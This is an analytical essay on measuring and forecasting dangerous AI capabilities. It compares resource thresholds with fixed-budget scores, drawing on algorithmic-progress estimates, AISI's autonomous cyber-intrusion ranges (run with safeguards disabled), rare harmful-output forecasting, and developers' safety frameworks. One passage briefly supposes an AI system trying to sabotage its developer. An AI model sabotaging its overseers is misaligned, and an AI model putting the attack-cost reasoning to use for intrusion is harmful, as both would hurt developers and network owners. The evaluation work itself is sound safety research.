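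A limit on training steps changes the shape of the curve if it affects some network sizes more than others. This may have happened when Basareh and colleagues fixed the width at 8 and added layers. The largest dataset the network could memorise rose from 730 facts with one layer to 4,850 with sixteen. The median successful run needed 51% of the allowed steps with one layer, but between 77% and 91% with more layers. The deeper networks might have memorised more with more steps, so the limit may partly explain why adding layers helped less than expected.

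### The same capability takes less compute each year

Plotting the threshold against time shows how the resources needed for a fixed level of performance change as methods improve. Hernandez and Brown measured the training compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose five guesses per image included the right label for 79.1% of test images. By 2019, researchers could train a network to that level with 44 times less compute, so the threshold had halved about every 16 months.

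The experiment was also sensitive to tuning. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps let many of the newer networks reach AlexNet's accuracy with two to four times less compute, although their final accuracy barely changed. The result also depended on how long AlexNet itself was trained. It had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its creators had stopped there, the measured improvement would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

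*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by Anson Ho for the research group Epoch AI, reviews the evidence for language models. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The most direct way to measure how compute thresholds change over time is to find the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given level of performance by each date, then fit a line. Few developers publish their training compute, so each line is fitted to only a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that compute efficiency improves more than 200 million times in a year.

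Combining many lines helps, but the estimate depends on how they are combined. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line for each of many capability levels. The median line implies a 16-fold annual reduction in the training compute needed, according to Ho's review, while a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, inflates such figures because researchers usually count only the small model's training compute.

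Experiments give lower rates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, with at least three seeds for each point on their capability curves. They defined the threshold as the least compute at which a combination reached a reference score on a set of easy benchmarks, and found that it fell by a factor of 1.57 a year. At their largest compute budget, better data alone cut the threshold 12-fold over the period, and better training methods and architectures cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gives a 44-fold reduction, but the annual rate for both together compounds to only about 15-fold over the same period.

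Patel and Han's experiment probably understates the current rate. It omits post-training, which follows the main training on text and has driven much recent progress, and some innovations may help only in larger models. They also warn that their results for training methods are less certain than the error bars indicate, because they did only limited tuning.

### The saving depends on the target

A single annual rate of algorithmic progress assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before them. It measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and subtracted an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute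 as a transformer to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

If adjusted loss falls with compute C as A × C^(−α), the threshold for a target loss ℓ is

T(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α).

If two methods have the same α, the ratio of their thresholds is the same for every target. If the newer method has a larger α, as transformers appear to, the ratio grows as the target gets harder. Part of the measured progress then comes from using more resources with existing methods.

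Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 training budgets and estimated that all the improvements since 2012 had cut the threshold 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this reduction came from the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data, both of which help more at larger scale. The extrapolation is long, because the experimental LSTM runs used roughly 1/100,000 of the compute in the 2023 budget. The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned, since researchers have published little about training large ones.

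The choice of reference model can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same modern mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token. The compute saved grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer.

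### Prices fall at a fixed level and rise at the frontier

The price of running a model to a given score has also fallen quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time,

where logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)) and β₂ gives the change in price at a constant score. They used only models that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

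| Benchmark | Annual fall in price at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. On the science questions, the price of scoring in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. A fall measured at an easy target may therefore be a poor guide to the fall at a hard one.

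An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found much faster declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it used the price per token. Because models also differ in how many tokens they use, that measure can overstate or understate the fall in total cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath. To score about 27%, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

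The price falls because developers train smaller models to match older, larger ones, models reach answers in fewer tokens, chips improve, and competition cuts profit margins. To separate these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because many companies can host them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute a roughly threefold annual price reduction to better algorithms in the broad sense, including better training data.

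Over the same period, the price of running whichever model had the best score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible because the best score gets harder to reach each year. If today's best score costs $1,000 to reach, these rates imply that the same score will cost $100 to $200 in a year, while next year's best will cost $3,000 to $18,000. Very roughly, without better technology, reaching next year's best score would cost 15 to 180 times as much as reaching today's. Better methods offset part of that increase, and developers pay the rest to run larger models and longer reasoning.

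Training follows the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost has grown 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. If that hardware trend continues and Ho's best guess is right, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for about $7 million a year from now. His 80% range gives a cost between $1.3 million and $34 million. These figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments a developer also has to pay for beforehand.

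Anyone who can download a trained model has to pay only to run it, not to train it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had reached the level of the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

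## Do thresholds predict dangerous capabilities better than fixed-budget scores?

To forecast when a dangerous skill will arrive, an evaluator has to detect it while attempts still rarely succeed. Suppose three successive models break into the same system once in 10,000 attempts, once in 1,000 and once in 100, and each attempt costs $5.

| Model | Expected cost per success | Chance that 100 attempts all fail | Chance that 10,000 attempts all fail |
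|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50,000 | 99% | 37% |
| Second | $5,000 | 90% | under 0.01% |
| Third | $500 | 37% | practically zero |

A test with 100 attempts costs $500 per model and has a 90% chance of finding no successes in either of the first two models. The cost per success falls tenfold with each model, as does the threshold for a 95% chance of at least one success, which drops from about 30,000 attempts to 3,000 and then 300. An evaluator who knew the first two thresholds could have forecast the third before anyone trained the third model.

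Running the first model until it succeeds once costs $50,000 on average, a hundred times the price of the small test. A fixed-budget test with 10,000 attempts costs the same and has a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Much of the threshold's apparent advantage therefore comes from the larger number of attempts.

### What is left at equal cost

Sampling each of the three models until it succeeds once costs $55,500 on average. The same money, divided equally, buys 3,700 attempts per model. With that many attempts, the first model has a 69% chance of never succeeding, while the third succeeds about 37 times, far more than needed. Sampling until success does better on the first model at the same cost because it spends most of the money on the model that succeeds least often. An evaluator could allocate attempts this way and still report success rates.

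The choice of axis makes less difference here than it seems to. If p is the success rate, the cost per success is 5/p dollars, so

log(cost) = log 5 − log p.

On a logarithmic scale, the success rate follows the same straight line as the resources needed per success, but flipped, so both give the same forecast. On a linear scale, success rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% all look like zero. An evaluator who has the data on attempts could fix this by switching to a logarithmic scale.

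The axis matters more when a score cannot be converted into a threshold, either because every run failed or because the score has saturated. For example, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is nearly 100% for both the second and third models, although one uses ten times the resources per success that the other does.

Forecasting from thresholds also takes more than one success per model. There is a 95% probability that the first model will need between about 250 and 37,000 attempts to succeed once. If an evaluator measures the first two models by a single success each and extends a line through the results to the third, the forecast will be off by a factor of about 18 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Waiting for ten successes from each cuts this to a factor of two, but costs $550,000.

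### Sampling until something passes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tried this approach on real models. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two pass, up to a cap of about 100,000 samples. It then estimates the success rate by dividing the number of passes by the number of samples. The researchers trained two series of language models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and general text. PassUntil detected success rates near 1 in 100,000 in the smaller models, which an ordinary test would have recorded as zero.

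To extrapolate from such rates, Hu and colleagues derived a formula from the way loss falls with model size. A model produces a correct answer only if it gets every token right. If its loss on each of those tokens falls as the same power of the number of parameters N, the chance of producing the whole answer is

P(N) = exp(−c × N^(−α)),

where c and α are constants for the task. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 tries and one with a billion succeeds once in 1,000. The formula then gives a model with 10 billion parameters a success rate of 1.6%, or one success in 63 tries. An evaluator who extended a straight line through the logarithms of the costs would have forecast one in ten. Even with perfect measurements of the small models, the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

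Hu and colleagues used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rates of the largest model. They first fitted the formula to the average over all questions. They then fitted it to each question separately, also using the models' loss on reference answers.

| Task and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
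| HumanEval (coding), code only | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (coding), mixed data | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed data | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed data | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper highlights its first forecast by question, which missed the true value by only 0.05%. That was the most accurate of four forecasts, and the one for Emoji Movie missed by 19%. Even a 19% error would be excellent for someone estimating the cost of an attack. The greater limitation is that the forecasts extrapolate only a short way. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and about 2.6 times the training compute. That compute gap equals about seven months of progress at the fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute that Epoch AI reports.

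The formula did worse on eight other tasks, which test whether a model can pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five of them, success rose faster and faster with model size instead of following the formula. If a dangerous skill accelerated like this, a forecast from small models would predict that it arrives later than it actually would. On the other three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples, so points were missing from the curve.

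A later experiment suggests that more attempts don't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used the Pythia models to predict how many of 128 school mathematics problems the largest model would solve in k attempts each. They fitted

−log(share solved) = E + B / C^a,

where C is training compute and E, B and a are constants that depend on k. Forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a hundredfold of the target's compute. The relative error in the left-hand side then settled at around 10% for both 1 and 100 attempts. With 10,000 attempts it was no lower, and the fit had to include models within about thirtyfold.

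A 10% error on this scale makes the cost per success wrong by a factor of about 1.6 when the success rate is 1%, and about 2.5 when it is 1 in 10,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to 10,000 attempts, because the logarithm is close to zero when a model solves nearly everything, so a small absolute error is a large relative one. The fit for single attempts had E at about 2, which misleadingly implies that the success rate would never exceed about 14%, however much compute the developer used. With 100 attempts, E fell to zero, which removed this ceiling.

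### Is a sudden leap real?

These forecasts bear on an older dispute about emergence, the sudden leaps in ability that some scaling curves show. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the suddenness comes from the researcher's choice of metric rather than a sudden change in the model. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps, and a model's accuracy at each step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%. Its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Someone who tested the model 100 times at 50% accuracy would probably see no successes and call the later success emergent, although the model's accuracy at each step had improved steadily.

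Hu and colleagues accept the argument that tests with too few samples hide gradual progress, but they object to replacing the metric with a smoother one, because people care about whether the program runs or the answer is right. A smooth curve of another quantity doesn't explain why those successes rise suddenly. Their method, PassUntil, keeps the original success criterion and detects lower success rates than tests with few samples can.

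Some leaps also seem to survive a change of metric. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The scores still stayed flat and then rose. PassUntil cannot determine whether leaps on such tests are artifacts of the metric, because a model that guesses among four options passes a quarter of the time. The two groups of seeds that Zhao and colleagues found also persisted under a continuous measure of error.

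Both sides can be right about different skills, so whether thresholds help depends on the skill. In the ten-step example, the expected number of attempts per success falls from 1,024 to 9 to fewer than 2, so an evaluator who runs enough attempts can detect the skill before it becomes reliable. If a model instead acquires a new internal mechanism at a certain size, the number of attempts it needs can also drop abruptly, and results from smaller models do little to predict the drop.

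Hu and colleagues offer such an explanation for the tasks on which improvement accelerated. They prove that multi-step reasoning cannot cause the acceleration if success at every step follows their formula, because the hardest step eventually limits the rate of improvement. Acceleration can occur if a model has several internal routes to an answer and a route that improves faster overtakes the others. A two-route curve fitted their results better than the original formula, but they acknowledge that this tests the idea only superficially.

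### Fine-tuning and rare prompts

Paying for more attempts isn't the only way to detect a skill early. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a task moves the point at which it beats chance towards weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. They fine-tuned partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, an openly available model family, on different amounts of data. They then fitted

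E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where E is the pretraining loss at which a model starts to beat chance after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, α and C are constants. To predict when models will do the task without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

This is a threshold scaling curve with its axes swapped. A model with a given pretraining loss needs a minimum number of examples to score above chance, and that number falls as models improve. The forecast is the point at which it falls to the number of examples in a prompt. Unlike the cost per success in the opening example, this threshold cannot be calculated from a model's ordinary score, which stays at chance throughout. Using examples as the resource therefore adds information that a higher-resolution version of the same test might miss.

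On all four benchmarks, the predicted point was within 0.1 loss units of the true one. In some cases the forecast worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute as those in the fit. Frontier compute grows that much in about ten months. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a capability tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the forecast reaches only about four months ahead. The approach also requires training examples of the skill, and few people have hundreds of good examples of a skill like carrying out a multi-day attack on a company network.

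*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, predicting whether a model that behaves well over a thousand prompts will misbehave over a hundred thousand. Each prompt has a small probability of producing the behaviour, and most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that this probability reaches or exceeds for only one prompt in n. The paper found that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, and estimated the trend from the ten highest-probability prompts in a small test.

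For example, suppose one prompt in 100 produces the behaviour at least once per 10,000 answers, and one in 1,000 produces it at least once per 1,000. The power law then predicts that one prompt in 100,000 will produce it about 2% of the time. It also gives a threshold of about 26,000 prompts, the number someone would have to try to expect one that produces the behaviour at least 1% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution of prompts.

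Most of these experiments avoided repeated sampling by choosing a specific harmful answer and reading its probability directly from the model, which takes a single pass through the network. Very rare behaviour can then be measured with little compute, but only if the evaluator can write down the dangerous output beforehand. A network intrusion with hundreds of actions has no single text that the evaluator could specify. The forecasts also cover only increased use of the same model, so they don't predict when a later model will become dangerous.

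### The best case for fixed-budget forecasts

Fixed-budget scores have a practical advantage in forecasting because thousands of them already exist. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines about 5,000 existing model evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it estimates the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute fall below. This score rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of compute.

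They then checked whether the boundary holds for later models. They divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, from mid-2022 to March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a forecast that ignored compute.

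A 2-point error is large when only 2% of models should be above the boundary, since it allows the actual share to be anywhere from 0% to 4%. Even a boundary that is much too high has an error of at most 2 points, because no more than 100% of models can be below it. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second measure that penalises a boundary for being too far from the scores, and this was also stable on the four benchmarks.

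The forecast failed on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, because too many newer models beat the boundary. In a separate fit by model size and date, the score attainable by a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period of the data, compared with 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Developers had learned to train models to reason much better without making them larger. Hacking skill has probably followed mathematics more closely than it has followed general knowledge, so the failure on MATH matters more for safety than the four successes.

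The tests between periods also stayed within the compute range of the earlier models. They show that a boundary can remain valid for a few months, but not that it can be extrapolated to models larger than any yet trained. PassUntil and the fine-tuning method both attempted such extrapolation, but only over short distances and with models trained in much the same way.

A fitted boundary can also give a threshold in training compute, which is the compute at which the best models reach a chosen score. Zhang and colleagues suggest this use. Thresholds taken from the curve contain the same information as the scores and all of their errors, and where the curve is flat, a small error in score becomes a large error in compute.

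Fixed-budget evaluation can also be inexpensive. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries at about 20% of the evaluation cost, and at 5% on two benchmarks, by testing models spread evenly across the range of compute. A fair comparison would use those savings to give the fixed-budget evaluation more attempts.

### From never to always

AISI's Zero Energy test is a hard case for forecasts based on either thresholds or fixed-budget scores. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that an AI agent tries to break into without human help. AISI's earlier ranges contained a planted route for the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has none and that security specialists reviewed its design. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the results for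 three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no successes | no successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the costs apply to an attacker who already has a foothold.

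The leap may be smaller than the table suggests. Twelve successes in twelve runs support a success rate above 78%. If Sol also had twelve runs, its failures would be consistent with any success rate up to 22%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Sol's fixed-budget score is zero, and its threshold is censored, meaning it is known only to lie above the budget tested.

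Once models could do the task, the threshold was a better measure than the fixed-budget score. Both Astra models scored 100%, but the older one needed about 2.6 times as much money to reach a 50% success rate. If the threshold had fallen by the same factor between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Sol would have needed about $1,100 per run. An evaluator could check this by giving Sol several times that amount. If Sol succeeded, that would suggest a larger budget could have revealed the skill one model earlier, while a failure would be evidence of a real jump in capability.

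Zero Energy could not have given any warning, because both Astra models existed before AISI finished testing it. Easier ranges did give some warning, and The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, had already shown rapid progress. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) cites an average of 15.6 steps for Claude Opus 4.6, with individual runs ranging from 11 to 22. Because no run finished all 32 steps, a score that counted only complete attacks would have been zero. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

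These results also allow a rough estimate of how the cost per success changed between versions. Bowley assumed that Mythos's runs cost about as much as Opus 4.6's and estimated $2,900 to $3,500 per success. The newer version doubled the success rate, which would have halved the cost per success if its runs cost the same. Two estimates for versions of one model are too few to fit a trend. AISI also found that Mythos was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so a cost measured under that limit may not have been the lowest possible.

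Other tests supported the same conclusion. On short, single-skill challenges, Irregular found that Sol already had a 94% success rate at simulated network attacks and 85% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Small gains like these can have large effects on a long attack. If an attack had 20 independent steps and no second chances, a 94% success rate at each step would give 29% overall, and 85% would give 4%. An evaluator who looked only at the short challenges would have seen scores near the maximum and little room for a large change.

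None of this predicted a date. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying AISI had expected the range to last much longer, and Thesis9 reports that AISI had to raise its forecasts repeatedly during 2026. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met its "Critical" risk threshold for cyber capability, having rated Sol one level lower. That warning came from testing Astra itself, not from extrapolating earlier models' results.

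To use the threshold for an easy range to predict when a hard one will be completed, a forecaster has to know how much harder the second range is. AISI says it cannot precisely quantify this difference for Zero Energy. Suppose the resources needed to complete any given attack fall tenfold a year. If Zero Energy takes three times the resources of The Last Ones, it comes within a given budget about six months after The Last Ones does. If it takes a hundred times the resources, the delay is two years. Measuring the easy range more accurately would not remove that uncertainty.

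Targets described as "hardened" can also differ in difficulty. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet the same model broke into AISI's hardened range in every completed run. Partial progress is also harder to score on such ranges. Evaluators can count completed steps in The Last Ones because it has a planned sequence. A network without an intended route has no such sequence, but evaluators can still record milestones such as the first stolen password or the first machine under the model's control.

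### A test that would settle it

None of these studies compares the two kinds of forecast on the same later models at the same financial cost. An experimenter could test this directly with models that are already public, for example by taking 20 open-weight models in order of release, forecasting from the first 12, and testing the forecasts on the last 8. The tasks could be 40 short hacking or programming challenges with automatic checks. They should be unpublished, so that no model has seen the answers.

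The definition of onset must not favour either measure. One neutral choice is the first release with at least a 50% chance of solving a task within $5 of attempts, since this can be stated as either a threshold or a fixed-budget score.

With equal spending, the experimenter would collect two sets of results from the 12 earlier models. In the first set, every model gets the same number of attempts at every task. In the second, attempts continue until a success, subject to the same total budget, and unsolved tasks count as censored. The experimenter then fits three trends to each set:

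- success rates on an ordinary scale, as most published evaluations report them;
- success rates on a logarithmic scale, with a correction for zeros;
- thresholds, with the censored values as lower bounds.

Comparing the two sets under the same kind of trend isolates the effect of how the evaluator allocates attempts, and comparing the trends within one set isolates the effect of the axis. Repeating everything with ten times the budget shows how much the extra resolution improves the forecasts. Two other forecasts would be useful for comparison, one from partial-progress scores and a simple one based on how long each task takes a skilled person.

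At 5 cents an attempt, spending an average of $5 per model on each task would cost $2,400 for each of the two sets. Establishing the true onset dates would take more attempts, costing perhaps $50 per task for each of the eight later models, or $16,000 in total. The basic experiment would cost about $21,000, and the version with ten times the forecasting budget would add $48,000. Both would cost little compared with testing one frontier model thoroughly. Long agent tasks would be more expensive, but they are closer to the capabilities that matter, and token thresholds might provide information about them that success rates cannot.

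Studies should report forecast error as the number of months between the forecast and actual onset, and count late forecasts separately because they leave people unprepared. If the last model still can't solve a task, the task's onset is censored, and a forecast of an earlier date is wrong by at least the time between that date and the model's release. The gaps between releases also limit precision. If models come out three months apart, nobody can tell a forecast that is one month off from one that is exactly right.

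Forecasters should commit to their dates before anyone tests the later models. The experimenter should then run those models twice, once with the tools available at the time of the forecast and once with the best current ones. Otherwise a new tool that speeds up every model would look like a failure to predict the models themselves.

The hardest problem is the small number of independent events. One unusually strong release might solve 15 of the 40 tasks at once, and every forecast for those tasks would then be wrong in the same direction. The uncertainty in the comparison therefore depends mainly on the number of releases, not the number of tasks. Forecasting from several starting dates could yield more information from the same models, but with eight later releases the experiment could still detect only a large difference between the methods.

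## How should a threshold be reported and read?

A measured threshold is an upper bound on the resources that a task requires. If an evaluator's agent breaks into a test network in 80% of runs with a budget of $400, anyone who copies the evaluator's method can do the same for $400, and someone with better prompts or tools may need less. In symbols, let Tₘ be the threshold with method m. The least that anyone needs is

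T* = min Tₘ over all possible methods m,

which can never be larger than the threshold for the one method tested.

Unlike a success, a failure limits the threshold only for the method tried. If the agent fails with $200, the threshold for that method is above $200, but T* could still be $50. The lower end of a bracket and a censored threshold therefore set no minimum for people who know a better method.

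OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, applies the same reasoning to scores, treating any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. If a model's true capability curve is higher than the measured one, the model also reaches any given target with a smaller budget than measured.

The upper bound holds only if the successes are real. Lucky runs, answers that were in the training data, and lax success criteria can all make a threshold too low. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, so the threshold for a 35% target would have been zero. Evaluators can catch this by testing a budget of zero. The bound also applies only to the tested task. AISI's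 Zero Energy network had no human defenders, so the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra (the successor to GPT-6 Astra) typically needed to break into it is not an upper bound on the cost of breaking into a defended company's network.

### Comparing a threshold with an actor's budget

A threshold is useful for a decision when compared with the resources available to a particular actor. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to start from the decision the results will inform, then specify who might cause harm and how, and only then choose the tasks. They also want experts to agree on what level of capability counts as dangerous before the results are in, to avoid disputes about it afterwards.

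Gekker and colleagues give the example of a decision-maker who worries that software developers might attack the critical infrastructure they work for. The dangerous level could be reached when a model's code spreads through a network and does damage in 10% of attempts. Gekker and colleagues leave the number of attempts to the wider risk assessment, but it determines how dangerous a 10% success rate is. An employee who can make 22 attempts unnoticed has a 90% chance of at least one success.

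Suppose an attack has a threshold of $40,000 for a 95% chance of success, and a government wants to know when a lone criminal with $2,000 could afford it using any available model. If T is the measured threshold, m is a safety margin for better methods and f is the factor by which prices fall each year, then after t years

projected threshold = T / (m × fᵗ).

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured how much the price of reaching a fixed score falls each year. The table uses two of their rates, about 5-fold for science questions and 12-fold for competition mathematics.

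| Margin for better methods | Threshold today, after the margin | Time until it reaches $2,000 if prices fall 5-fold a year | Time if prices fall 12-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $40,000 | 22 months | 14 months |
| 3-fold | $13,333 | 14 months | 9 months |
| 10-fold | $4,000 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 33-fold | $1,212 | already below | already below |

The margin matters more here than how fast prices fall. The 33-fold figure comes from a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups by Exgentic, cited by Hugging Face, in which the cost of the same tasks varied by that factor between set-ups. An evaluator who has compared many set-ups and kept the cheapest can justify a smaller margin than one who stopped at the first that worked.

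The same calculation shows how long a failed test stays reassuring. If every run up to $10,000 failed, a threefold margin reduces the limit to $3,333. With prices falling fivefold a year, the limit would drop below the criminal's $2,000 in about four months, so the evaluator should repeat the test by then. A new model may make the result obsolete sooner, as happened when GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 Sol.

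A developer who keeps control of a model can retest it when methods improve and restrict access if necessary. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back, so the margin has to cover every improvement in tools and fine-tuning for as long as people use the model.

If one failed attempt prevents further attempts, the right measure is the success rate of a single attempt with the largest budget the actor could use, not the resources needed to succeed. This applies, for example, when a failure would alert the defenders or expose an AI system that is trying to sabotage its developer. If 300 attempts in a realistic test all fail, the evaluator can rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Even when each attacker gets only one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of attackers. If 100 attackers each try a different target with a 1.7%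 chance of success, that chance is 82%.

### What developers commit to

The main developers' safety frameworks describe dangerous capabilities and the people who might misuse them, but give little guidance on how much compute to spend on testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, comes closest to stating an actor's budget, though it has no rule about test-time compute. Its risk threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns what a well-resourced team could do with the model. Its example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities.

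Another of Anthropic's risk thresholds includes a cost limit. One way to meet the threshold is for models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If those staff cost $500 million a year, the limit would be about $2.5 billion. Models that needed $10 billion to do the same work would not meet the threshold, but they would if their running cost fell to a quarter of that, even if their abilities stayed the same.

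OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has a risk threshold based on time. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that rate for several months. Cost also affects which dangers the framework covers, because a harm can count as new if people could already cause it, but not as cheaply.

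In its tests, OpenAI aims to elicit everything that its assumed adversary could. Evaluators use the most capable settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, they may also fine-tune the model. These instructions don't specify an amount of money or tokens. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after Astra came close to the critical level for cyberattacks.

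Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists inference compute (also called test-time compute) among the things its evaluators try to apply in appropriate amounts, but does not define an appropriate amount. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that its evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect outsiders to try harder at that than its own staff do.

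All three companies have some kind of safety margin, but none is a fixed number. Google sets alert levels below its risk thresholds so it can respond before a model reaches those thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, says OpenAI has treated models as past a risk threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

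Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer to allow for further scaling and mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with a requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries, because it said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Some tests had also left out basic techniques such as choosing the best of several answers, though the company thought it unlikely that the tests had greatly understated the models' abilities.

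Anthropic was right that a single buffer cannot suit every task, since Exgentic's results show that changing the set-up alone can make more than a sixfold difference. But evaluators don't need a mature science to state what they spent. Under the current wording, one developer could spend $100 on a test and another $100,000, and each could consider its effort appropriate.

Some published results, such as those in the GPT-5.2 system card and from the Zero Energy test, include costs. Readers can use these costs to compare a result with an actor's budget, though the frameworks don't require them.

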